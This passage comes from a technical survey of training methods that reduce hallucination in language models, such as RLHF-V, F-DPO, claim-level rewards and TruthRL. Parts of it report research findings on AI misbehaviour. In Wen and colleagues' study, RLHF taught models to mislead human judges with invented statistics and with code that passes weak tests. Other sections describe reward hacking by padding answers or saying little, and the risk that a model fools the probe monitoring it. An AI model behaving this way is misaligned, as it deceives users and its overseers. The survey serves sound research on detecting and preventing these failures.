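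The data set contains corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The average corrected description has 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 16.5%, with the rest divided among attributes, actions and other errors.

### The weighted preference loss

Ordinary DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. RLHF-V gives the corrected tokens more weight:

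score(answer) = (1/N) × [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

N = number of unchanged tokens + γ × number of corrected tokens

This score replaces the log probability of each answer in the DPO loss, for both the model in training and the frozen copy. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. If a description has 60 unchanged tokens and 10 corrected ones, the corrected tokens carry 50/110, or 45%, of the weight. With γ = 1 they would carry 14%. Dividing by N prevents long answers from getting higher scores because of their length.

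Even without the extra weight, a corrected pair focuses the training on the errors. The two versions are identical up to the first correction, so in ordinary DPO that part cancels out. Any text they share after that doesn't cancel exactly, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it.

### Fewer errors, and somewhat less detail

The researchers applied the method to Muffin, a model whose language component has 13 billion parameters. The table's second column is the share of descriptions that mention a common object not in the image. The third is the share of 146 responses in which human annotators found any hallucination. GPT-4 gave the scores in the last two columns by comparing responses with reference material.

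| Model | Absent objects | Any hallucination | Informativeness | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 50.5% | 74.7% | 33.4 | 79.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1% | 72.6% | 39.9 | 74.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 25.9% | 63.7% | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 46.3% | 61.0% | 39.2 | 75.5 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2% | 55.5% | 40.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 47.6 | 102.5 |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination applies only to objects in the 146 responses, where the rate fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Across all types of error, the relative reduction was 26%, and more than half of the responses still contained a mistake.

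The corrections also account for only part of the improvement. Before using them, the researchers fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a collection of questions about images with human answers. That step alone lowered the overall rate from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. It didn't reduce errors about objects, so the improvement there seems to come from the corrections. The evidence for the weighted loss is weak. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave an overall rate of 57.5%, only three responses worse than the weighted loss, and made fewer errors about numbers.

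The case for corrections over rankings is stronger. The researchers also trained their model on 2,200 human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project that used ordinary preference training. The model had a similar hallucination rate when they trained it on just 200 corrected descriptions.

Corrections also made the model less likely to mention an absent object because it suits the scene. Models often mention a person when shown a street, for example. The researchers compared hallucination rates for common objects in four kinds of scene with the rates for the same objects across all images. In the matching scenes, the rate was on average 9.2 percentage points higher for LLaVA 1.5, 5.0 points higher for GPT-4V and 1.7 points higher for RLHF-V.

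RLHF-V's scores for helpfulness are mixed, although Yu and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't make the model less helpful. Scores improved for informativeness and conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. RLHF-V and GPT-4V mentioned objects absent from the image at similar rates, but GPT-4V covered much more, mentioning 2.1 times as many objects per response.

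When the researchers fine-tuned their model on 1,200 descriptions written by GPT-4V, it mentioned many more objects, but its overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. GPT-4V processed images at a much higher resolution, so its descriptions probably included details the smaller model couldn't detect. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a text model on facts it hadn't already learned.

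### What human labels cost

Training RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight A100 processors, so annotators' time accounts for most of the cost. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a study of text output, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of answers overall and £0.60 to check a pair for specific errors. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies that checking a pair usually took less than three minutes.

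Rewriting a description takes longer than scoring one. If each of RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections took ten minutes, which is only a guess, they would take 233 hours and cost about £3,000 at £13 an hour. This suggests that a small set of corrections is affordable. Covering every subject that users ask about would cost far more, and the corrections become less useful as models change. Applying RLHF-V's data and method to another model, LLaVA, reduced its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms.

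### Replacing the annotators with a model

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, removed the human annotators. The first author is the same as for RLHF-V, and the new method also judges small pieces of an answer:

1. The model in training writes several descriptions of the same image.
2. A language model splits each description into separate claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20".
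3. A labelling model receives each claim as a yes-or-no question about the image.
4. The description with fewer rejected claims becomes the better answer in a preference pair.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, then writes new descriptions for the next round.

The researchers also remove some pairs so that the better and worse answers have almost the same average length. Otherwise the model could learn to reduce its errors by writing less.

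With LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the labelling model, the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and the share of its responses with any hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. For a 12-billion-parameter model that labelled its own answers, the share of responses with any hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V. The 12-billion-parameter model's score on a general test of image understanding rose slightly, from 39.7 to 40.9.

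Splitting answers into claims was crucial because whole answers are hard to judge for models as well as for people. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the labelling model's pairs when it judged claims, but only 66.7% when it scored whole responses. The model trained on claim judgments mentioned absent objects in 20.6% of its descriptions, compared with 53.1% for the one trained on whole-response scores.

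The researchers also compared the two kinds of label using LLaVA 1.5 7B and the prompts from RLHF-V. After training on the human corrections, 28.5% of the model's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 10.1% after training on the automatic labels. The annotators had corrected descriptions by other models, which made different mistakes from LLaVA's, so the gap doesn't show that the labelling model was more accurate than they were. A third version, which took the better answers from the human data and the worse ones from LLaVA, had a rate of 25.7%. The researchers suggest that the model learned superficial differences between the two styles. Labels therefore work best when both answers come from the model in training, which costs much less to arrange with an automatic labeller than with people.

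Automatic labels still take a lot of computation. Collecting them for the 7B model took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, eight times as long as training. Human labels remain useful, because adding RLHF-V's corrections to the automatic labels reduced hallucination further.

### Raters trust confident answers

A common objection to human feedback is that raters reward answers that sound right. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, while another group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores most. Factual errors lowered them much less, so training a model on such scores would only weakly reward factual accuracy.

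Checking specifically for factual errors didn't remove the bias. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though its facts hadn't changed. They seem to have let a general impression influence their other judgments.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an assertive style, then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

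| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are uncertain, and they knew what they were looking for. Still, the gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

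Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

Ouyang and colleagues instructed their contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much as a result. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Instructions can therefore lead raters to favour hedging over confidence, but a rater who rewards every hedge isn't checking facts either.

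### When training makes errors harder to find

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether reinforcement learning exploits these weaknesses. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

The researchers trained one question-answering model with a reward based on human ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check code with a few simple tests.

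They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Each comparison used 250 questions.

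| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in accuracy don't affect it. After the models were trained on human ratings, readers misjudged their answers more than half the time.

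The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. They invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, they produced plausible statistics, selected quotations that supported the wrong answer and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the students' errors in judging them.

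When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the human-like reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and only two tasks, so the effect may differ in size in current models. People also had only three minutes, which is too short to read a 5,000-token passage properly. They would have caught more errors with more time, but many of the ratings that developers collect are just as hurried.

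### How far better raters can help

People can judge these answers well under better conditions. For the answer key in the question-answering experiment, three to five people judged each question without a time limit, and the majority decided. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-paid raters, or combining the judgments of several. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) adds that clear guidelines and written reasons can reduce bias, but that groups of experts may still disagree.

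Access to sources helps raters less if they don't have time to use them. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but still missed most of the errors the researchers found. At under three minutes for two answers, they could have looked up very few claims.

Correcting segments solves part of this problem, because the annotator has to examine each claim rather than rely on a general impression. RLHF-V's results with 200 corrections are the best evidence that this makes human labels more useful, but Wen and colleagues leave open whether detailed feedback would stop annotators from approving the persuasive errors in their study. RLHF-V's annotators also had an unusually easy source to check, since everything they needed was in the image. A biography may contain dozens of claims that each require a separate search. The effort of checking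 is therefore the main obstacle for long factual texts. Later methods such as F-DPO use automatic fact labels to repair preference pairs that favour the false answer.

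## Automatic fact checks as the training signal: F-DPO and claim-level rewards

A program can check facts far more cheaply than a person. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per short biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, therefore ranked answers automatically. They had a model write ten biographies of each person and scored each one with FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores became a preference pair for DPO, giving up to 45 pairs per person. They also tried scoring biographies by the model's confidence in each claim, which needs no source. The 7-billion-parameter model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Only training on the Wikipedia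 score both added correct statements and removed incorrect ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that ordinary fine-tuning and preference tuning often make a model state more falsehoods, and adapted both stages to favour factual answers.

### F-DPO: repairing pairs that favour the false answer

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing preference data, in which raters have sometimes chosen a fluent but false answer over a plainer true one. Its method, F-DPO, needs only a label for each answer, h = 0 if it is factual and h = 1 if it contains a hallucination.

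Ordinary DPO minimises − log σ( β m ), where m is the increase in the better answer's log probability during training minus the increase in the worse answer's.

F-DPO makes two changes. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, it swaps them. It then subtracts a margin λ from m whenever the better answer is factual and the worse one is not:

F-DPO loss = − log σ( β ( m − λ Δh ) ), where Δh = h(worse) − h(better)

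After the swap, Δh is either 1 or 0. It is 0 when both answers are factual or both are hallucinated, and the loss is then the same as in ordinary DPO.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a rater prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra". The Sydney answer is labelled 1 and the Canberra answer 0, so F-DPO swaps the pair and Canberra becomes the better answer. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. The table compares the two losses on the swapped pair, assuming that β is 0.1, a common value. The push is how strongly the loss drives the answers apart, as a share of its maximum.

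| m | DPO loss | DPO push | F-DPO loss | F-DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 50% | 10.0 | almost 100% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 5% | 7.0 | 99.9% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0% | 0.69 | 50% |

At the start, the margin only doubles the gradient. Its main effect comes later, when F-DPO keeps separating the answers long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped. An m of 100 is extreme for one-word answers but less so for long ones, since log probabilities add up over tokens. With two 200-token answers, reaching 100 takes an average change in log probability of 0.25 per token in each answer.

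### Results on seven models

The training data came from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the answers. A model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. The final set had 45,000 pairs, of which 20,000 paired a factual answer with a hallucinated one.

For the test, GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of all answers that scored below 5. GPT-4o-mini scored helpfulness separately.

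| Model | Hallucination rate: original | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | Helpfulness: original | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 4.51 | 6.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 6.79 | 7.23 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 | 7.21 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 | 5.57 | 7.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 | 4.76 | 7.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 7.30 | 7.45 |
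| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 7.90 | 8.43 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which supports the concern that preference data can reward falsehoods. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. It also lowered the rate relative to the original model in every case except Gemma-2-2B, where the rate rose from 0.098 to 0.116.

The swap and the margin both help. On Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 0.080 with ordinary DPO, 0.036 with the swap alone, 0.032 with the margin alone, and 0.008 with both. On Qwen3-8B, the margin reduced the rate much more than the swap did. One reason may be that the margin already neutralises pairs in the wrong order. For an unswapped pair whose preferred answer contains a hallucination, Δh is −1, so the formula adds 100 to m, the loss almost vanishes, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

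### The same model as labeller and judge

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so F-DPO may partly have trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. However, the labelling prompt was stricter than the scoring prompt. It counted vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, while the scoring prompt told the judge not to be harsh, so an answer with a few errors could still score 6 or 7 and not count as a hallucination. On a sample of answers, the judge's scores correlated well with those of human annotators (0.8).

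But the judge's factuality scores depended on more than facts. In one published example, it gave a 1 to an answer that complied with a request to help break into encrypted communications and a 9 to a refusal. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect better handling of harmful requests.

The gains also mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts scored by the same judge. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in four models and raised it in three, usually by very little. Qwen3-8B, which improved most in the main test, rose from 0.017 to 0.030. The original Qwen3-8B scored 8.21 for helpfulness on AlpacaEval but only 4.76 in the main test. This large gap suggests that something other than missing knowledge, perhaps the format of its answers, lowered its scores in the main test. If so, the fall in its hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084 in that test overstates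 how many factual errors F-DPO removed.

The best independent evidence comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has a fixed answer key. Qwen2.5-14B chose the one true answer 50.0% of the time originally, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

Helpfulness, the only proxy for coverage, rose in all seven models on the main test, so the models probably didn't reduce errors by giving empty answers. However, nobody counted the true claims in the answers, and Chaduvula and colleagues describe F-DPO's answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise.

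A single label per answer is also crude, because one wrong date makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence instead, so the model learns only from the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect ones in the worse answer.

### Using the model's own likely errors: PretrainRL

For short facts, a database can replace the judge. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) takes facts from Wikidata and uses the true answer as the better one in each pair. The worse answers are falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability. To find them, *PretrainRL* collects the model's most probable answers to many questions of one type, such as "Who was the composer of…?", and lists the 20 most frequent. It then draws five wrong answers from this list for each question.

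They argue that common facts interfere with learning rare ones. If a corpus mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to associate shoes with red regardless of brand. Lowering the probability of "red" for Brand B should make it easier for the model to learn "blue".

DPO alone can't reliably make the true answer more likely, because its loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the true answer has a probability of 0.1% and the false one 40%. Cutting the false answer to 4% reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the true one to 1%, but can leave the true answer at 0.1%. PretrainRL therefore adds the usual next-token loss on the true answer. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

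| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| PretrainRL (both) | 37.7% | 48.6% |

The larger Qwen3-14B improved from 19.4% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues trained on the PopQA questions and describe no separate test set, so these results seem to measure how well a model learns a given list of facts. They don't show that it would make fewer errors about other facts. Some other abilities declined moderately. Qwen3-4B lost 5.7 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 2.7 on school mathematics, but gained 2.8 on harder mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning made performance collapse on all three.

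### Rewarding long answers claim by claim

A long answer has no single correct version to compare it with, so the reward has to be based on checking its claims one by one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Such models tended to hallucinate more in long answers. On six tests, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was on average 10 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without this kind of reasoning.

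The checker, VeriScore, uses a language model to split an answer into claims, as FActScore does, and to check each claim against Google search results. Rewarding only the share of supported claims made models write less, because an answer with one safe claim scores as well as an answer with 50 correct ones. Adding a reward for detail then led models to include irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model answered that he was an immigration attorney and continued with a long, accurate account of immigration law.

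The final reward has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if better than the original model's answer, otherwise 0]

T is the number of claims and F is the number the checker finds supported. In the third part, the original model makes the comparison based on general quality and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The table calculates the first two parts for three invented answers, with λ = 0.1.

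| Supported claims / all claims | Share supported | F / (T + 1) | 0.1 × log(1 + F) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 5 / 5 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.18 | 1.01 |
| 40 / 50 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.16 |

The longest answer scores highest despite its ten unsupported claims. If λ were below about 0.026, the five-claim answer would score higher. By choosing λ, developers therefore decide how many falsehoods to accept in return for more information.

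For each prompt, the model wrote a group of answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Across the six tests, the hallucination rate, measured as the share of unsupported claims, fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points. The number of supported claims rose by 23%, and a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's slightly more than half the time. These results are stronger evidence than F-DPO's because they measure coverage directly. Training used a faster version of VeriScore and the final tests used the original, but both follow the same procedure, so they could make the same errors.

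### Padding, silence and the Baichuan-M3 reward

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Baichuan on its 235-billion-parameter medical model, describes similar problems. The company had trained an earlier model with a task reward that scored answers against a list of medical criteria. As scores levelled off, the model added rarer clinical details to gain a few more points, which increased the risk of hallucination.

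Subtracting the share of false claims from the task reward penalises hallucination, but a model can reduce that share without correcting anything. If 4 of its 20 claims are false, adding 20 true but trivial claims halves the share from 20% to 10%. A model can also avoid the penalty by saying very little. In Baichuan's experiment, the plain penalty reduced hallucination but severely lowered the model's medical score.

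Baichuan changed the penalty in two ways. It first groups claims with the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true claim in other words no longer helps. Each remaining claim gets a weight w, and the penalty is the weighted share of claims that the checker refuted or could not confirm:

factual penalty = − Σ w (refuted or uncertain claims) / Σ w (all claims)

The weight is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. Baichuan intends this to make errors in core diagnostic statements count more than those in marginal text. However, similarity to a sentence doesn't measure medical importance. A trivial sentence that states one true fact would closely match the claim extracted from it and could get a high weight. The grouping discourages repetition, but the weighting may do less to discourage padding with new trivia.

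The other change is a gate, which applies the penalty only when the answer is already good:

total reward = task reward + g × factual penalty

g = σ( 10 × (task reward − 0.85) / 0.20 )

The task reward runs from 0 to 1. At a task reward of 0.75, g is under 1% and the penalty hardly matters. g rises to 50% at 0.85 and to over 99% at 0.95. A model can't get a high reward by saying little, because a poor answer gets a low task reward and would face almost no penalty anyway.

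The formula implies a drawback of the gate: an answer's total reward can fall when its task reward rises. Suppose 20% of an answer's weighted claims are false. With a task reward of 0.80, its total is 0.785. If the task reward rose to 0.90 with the same share of false claims, the total would fall to 0.715. Near the middle of the gate, this can happen whenever the weighted share of false claims exceeds 8%. Before training with this reward, the model's average share of refuted or uncertain claims was also about 8%, so some answers probably fell in that range.

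The combined system still worked well. HealthBench in the table is a test of medical answers.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high setting | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Refuted claims fell by almost half, but the HealthBench score also dropped by 1.1 points. The paper's headline hallucination rate of 3.5% counts an uncertain claim as half an error. On that measure, Baichuan-M3 does slightly better than GPT-5.2 (December 2025), but only because it made fewer uncertain claims. The evaluation used a more careful version of the training checker, with a better claim extractor and live searches, so it was again not independent of the training.

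Baichuan also tested whether the model's false claims matched its stored knowledge. The share that did rose clearly after training, to 44.9%. The company concludes that the reward mainly stopped the model from contradicting its own knowledge and did not add new facts. This implies that claim-level rewards and training on synthetic text complement each other, because they reduce different errors.

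*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the gate for tasks such as summarising, where the facts come from a supplied text. It rewards good writing only if a judge finds no hallucination. In the table, the general score comes from a set of difficult everyday prompts.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Summaries with a hallucination | Creative writing | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
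| Hallucination reward only | 0.7% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| Gated reward (HARPO) | 1.1% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Rewarding only the absence of hallucination made answers shorter and writing worse, while rewarding only good writing more than tripled the hallucination rate. The gated reward avoided both problems. HARPO also moved gradually from creative tasks to factual ones during training, and mixing the tasks randomly instead raised the hallucination rate from 1.1% to 4.1%.

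The true rates are probably higher than these low figures, because the judge that measured them caught only 61% of the human-labelled summaries that contained a hallucination. The same judge supplied the reward, so training may also have favoured the kinds of error it misses, which would make the true rates higher still.

### What checking costs

Reinforcement learning needs far more checks than a one-off evaluation. Suppose a developer has 4,000 prompts, as Chen and colleagues did, and the model writes eight answers to each. Having people check all 32,000 answers at $4 each would cost about $128,000. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so checking them one at a time would take 44 days. Chen and colleagues ran the extraction, searches and checks in parallel, which reduced the average to under five seconds per answer, or 44 hours in total. That speed requires a pool of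 processors running copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the method saves more time than computation.

Baichuan stores its verdicts on claims and reuses them when a new claim has the same wording or a very similar meaning. This saves work because answers to the same medical question tend to make the same claims. The share of claims it could match to a stored verdict rose from under 40% early in training to around 80%, and the number of searches fell by about 85%. The method can confuse claims that differ only in a detail, such as the dose of a drug, which is a serious weakness for medical advice.

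Baichuan also replaced GPT-5 with an 8-billion-parameter model for extracting claims. The smaller model found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found. Claims that the extractor misses carry no penalty, so using a smaller model can leave more errors undetected.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes searches from the training loop. The method prepares a checklist of facts that the original model can state correctly, and trains a separate model to estimate whether claims are true. The reward measures both how much of the checklist an answer covers and how accurate the answer is. Because the checklist contains only facts the original model could already state, the reward doesn't encourage guessing at others.

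### Reading the reward from inside the model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A model's internal state often contains information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states a falsehood. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Google's Gemma 3 12B:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labels the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or not.
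2. One probe learns to find the claims, and another learns to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's internal activity.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the error, and this estimate forms the main part of the reward.

The trained model and its probes together reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own, and 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved an error. The other 35 came from inserting those corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the text that followed more accurate. For each flagged claim, the system also generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose one.

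Much of this reduction doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and its own corrections inserted. A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes would get the 10% reduction.

That 10% did not come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training. With inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's uncorrected answers 50.9% of the time. The trained model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell by two points, while most other test scores hardly changed.

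The probes flagged only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were actually supported. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%.

The main advantage is cost. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 to compute, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The lower figure covers only the rewards, not the Gemini labels needed to train the probes.

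A model trained against a probe may learn to fool it. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues applied the reward probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the text written by the model in training. The model in training could therefore influence the reward only through its text, not by changing its internal activity. They found no sign of evasion over 360 training steps, but warn that longer training might produce it. Gemini both supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini tends to make, although the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

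## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know: TruthRL

Claim-level rewards mainly stop a model from contradicting what it has already learned. They help less when it never learned the answer and can only guess or decline. Unlike most tests, TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method from the University of Virginia and Meta, scores "I don't know" below a right answer but above a wrong one.

### Why tests reward guessing

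If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response under this kind of grading, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including tests of science, mathematics and software repair. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores each response from 1 to 10, and the scoring instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some false details.

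They expect new hallucination tests to achieve little as long as the main benchmarks penalise declining to answer. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still scores better than declining whenever the search fails.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

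expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, which gives the ordinary net score, and at t = 0.9 it is nine points.

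Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues add the step of stating the threshold in the question. One model can then do well at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more will depend on the size of the penalty.

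Heavy penalties also require a very accurate answer key. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, about 3% of that test's questions or answers are faulty. At t = 0.9, a model with perfect knowledge could lose 27 points on those questions and score only 70 out of 100.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

Before TruthRL, developers usually taught models to decline by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, describes a typical procedure:

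1. Phi-4 answers each of a set of trivia questions several times, which shows how often it is right.
2. GPT-4o writes a correct answer, a refusal, an impossible version of the question, and a refusal for that version.
3. For SFT, the target is the correct answer if Phi-4 was usually right and the refusal if it was usually wrong. The target for every impossible question is a refusal.
4. For DPO, the correct answer beats the refusal if Phi-4 was sometimes right, and the refusal beats a wrong answer if Phi-4 was sometimes wrong.

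Without this training, Phi-4 almost never declined to answer. When asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. As training went on, it attempted fewer SimpleQA questions.

Its official SimpleQA score got worse, however. F1 fell from 3.7% after SFT to 3.0% after DPO, which was also below the base model's score. For a model this weak, almost any extra guess raises F1. Microsoft still considers the final model better and uses a hypothetical example to explain why. A model that always guesses might get 6% of questions right and 94% wrong. After refusal training, it might get 3% right and 3% wrong, and decline the rest. Its F1 would fall from 6% to 5.7%, but its net score (right minus wrong) would rise from −88 to 0.

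But the model in the example also loses half of its right answers. After the training, Phi-4 still sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible name.

Another weakness is that developers label in advance which questions the model should decline. The model's knowledge changes during training, so some of those labels become wrong.

### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A second language model grades each response by comparing it with a reference answer.

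The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, subject to the usual KL penalty.

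For comparison, the researchers also trained a version with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The following table shows the advantages for three invented groups of four responses.

| Group | Reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 declined | Three-valued | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| | Right-or-wrong | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
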